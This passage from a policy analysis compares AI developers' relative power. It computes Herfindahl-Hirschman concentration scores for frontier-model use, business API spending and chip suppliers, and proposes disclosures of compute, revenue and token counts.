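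The gap in power between developers depends heavily on whether one developer holds all these advantages or different developers each hold one. Suppose three developers are equal except that each has twice the others' strength in one factor, the first in quality, the second in copies and the third in access. Each has a power of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, so the advantages cancel out. If one developer has all three advantages, it has a power of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the others have 1 each.

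The three American leaders are closer to the first case. The advantages coincide much more between the United States and China, since American developers lead in model quality, compute and revenue. China has more spare electricity and perhaps wider adoption among companies, but these offset only part of the American lead. The standings are therefore better evidence of multipolarity among American companies than between the two countries.

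Even among the companies, the balance could change if one advantage leads to others, for instance if Google's money buys it more compute and then a better model. An early sign would be one developer rising in several rows of the table at once. Developers can also combine their advantages by agreement, as Anthropic does when it rents chips from Google.

### How concentrated the market looks

Economists measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800.

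Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the use of frontier models a score of about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal companies. Menlo's shares of business API spending give a very different result:

55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

That is equivalent to about two and a half equal-sized companies. The market looks competitive by use but highly concentrated by spending, partly because Chinese models do a lot of cheap work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between companies and finds the equivalent of almost 28 for AI models. It acknowledges that revenue shares would probably show more concentration, and finds that concentration is rising even as more companies enter. Spending seems the best of the three measures for judging who can pay for the next generation of chips, while use is better for judging whose models people depend on.

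These figures exclude the developers' suppliers, which often dominate their markets more than the developers do. Akimitsu gives the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip a score of 8,100, because one company does almost 90 percent of it. The machines for making the most advanced chips score 10,000. All the leading developers depend on these suppliers, directly or through cloud companies, so the suppliers limit each developer's power without making any one developer stronger than the rest.

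### What developers could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be a quarterly figure for each developer's computing capacity, divided among training, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes this as fairly feasible because companies probably already track their compute closely. The main difficulty is agreeing on the categories. Only OpenAI has published its total capacity over several years.

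Epoch AI's ranges imply that OpenAI had between 0.6 and 1.9 times as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. If DeepMind published a total that matched Epoch's median, that range would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.4. Developers could also say how much of their capacity they rent and when the contracts end, which would show how much of that capacity a supplier could take away.

Revenue would be much easier to compare if every developer reported it before and after the cloud companies' share, and separated business revenue from consumer revenue. To make token counts comparable, developers would need to separate the text that models generate from the text they read or reuse, and count large and small models separately. Governments could publish how many staff use each model without revealing what they use it for.

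Developers would object that competitors could use this information. Publishing it six months late would reduce that risk, but a company whose capacity quadruples every year would by then have twice the capacity it reported. Developers' disclosures would also be incomplete. DeepSeek, for example, can't count the copies of its models that other companies run, so Amazon and the other hosts would have to publish those numbers.
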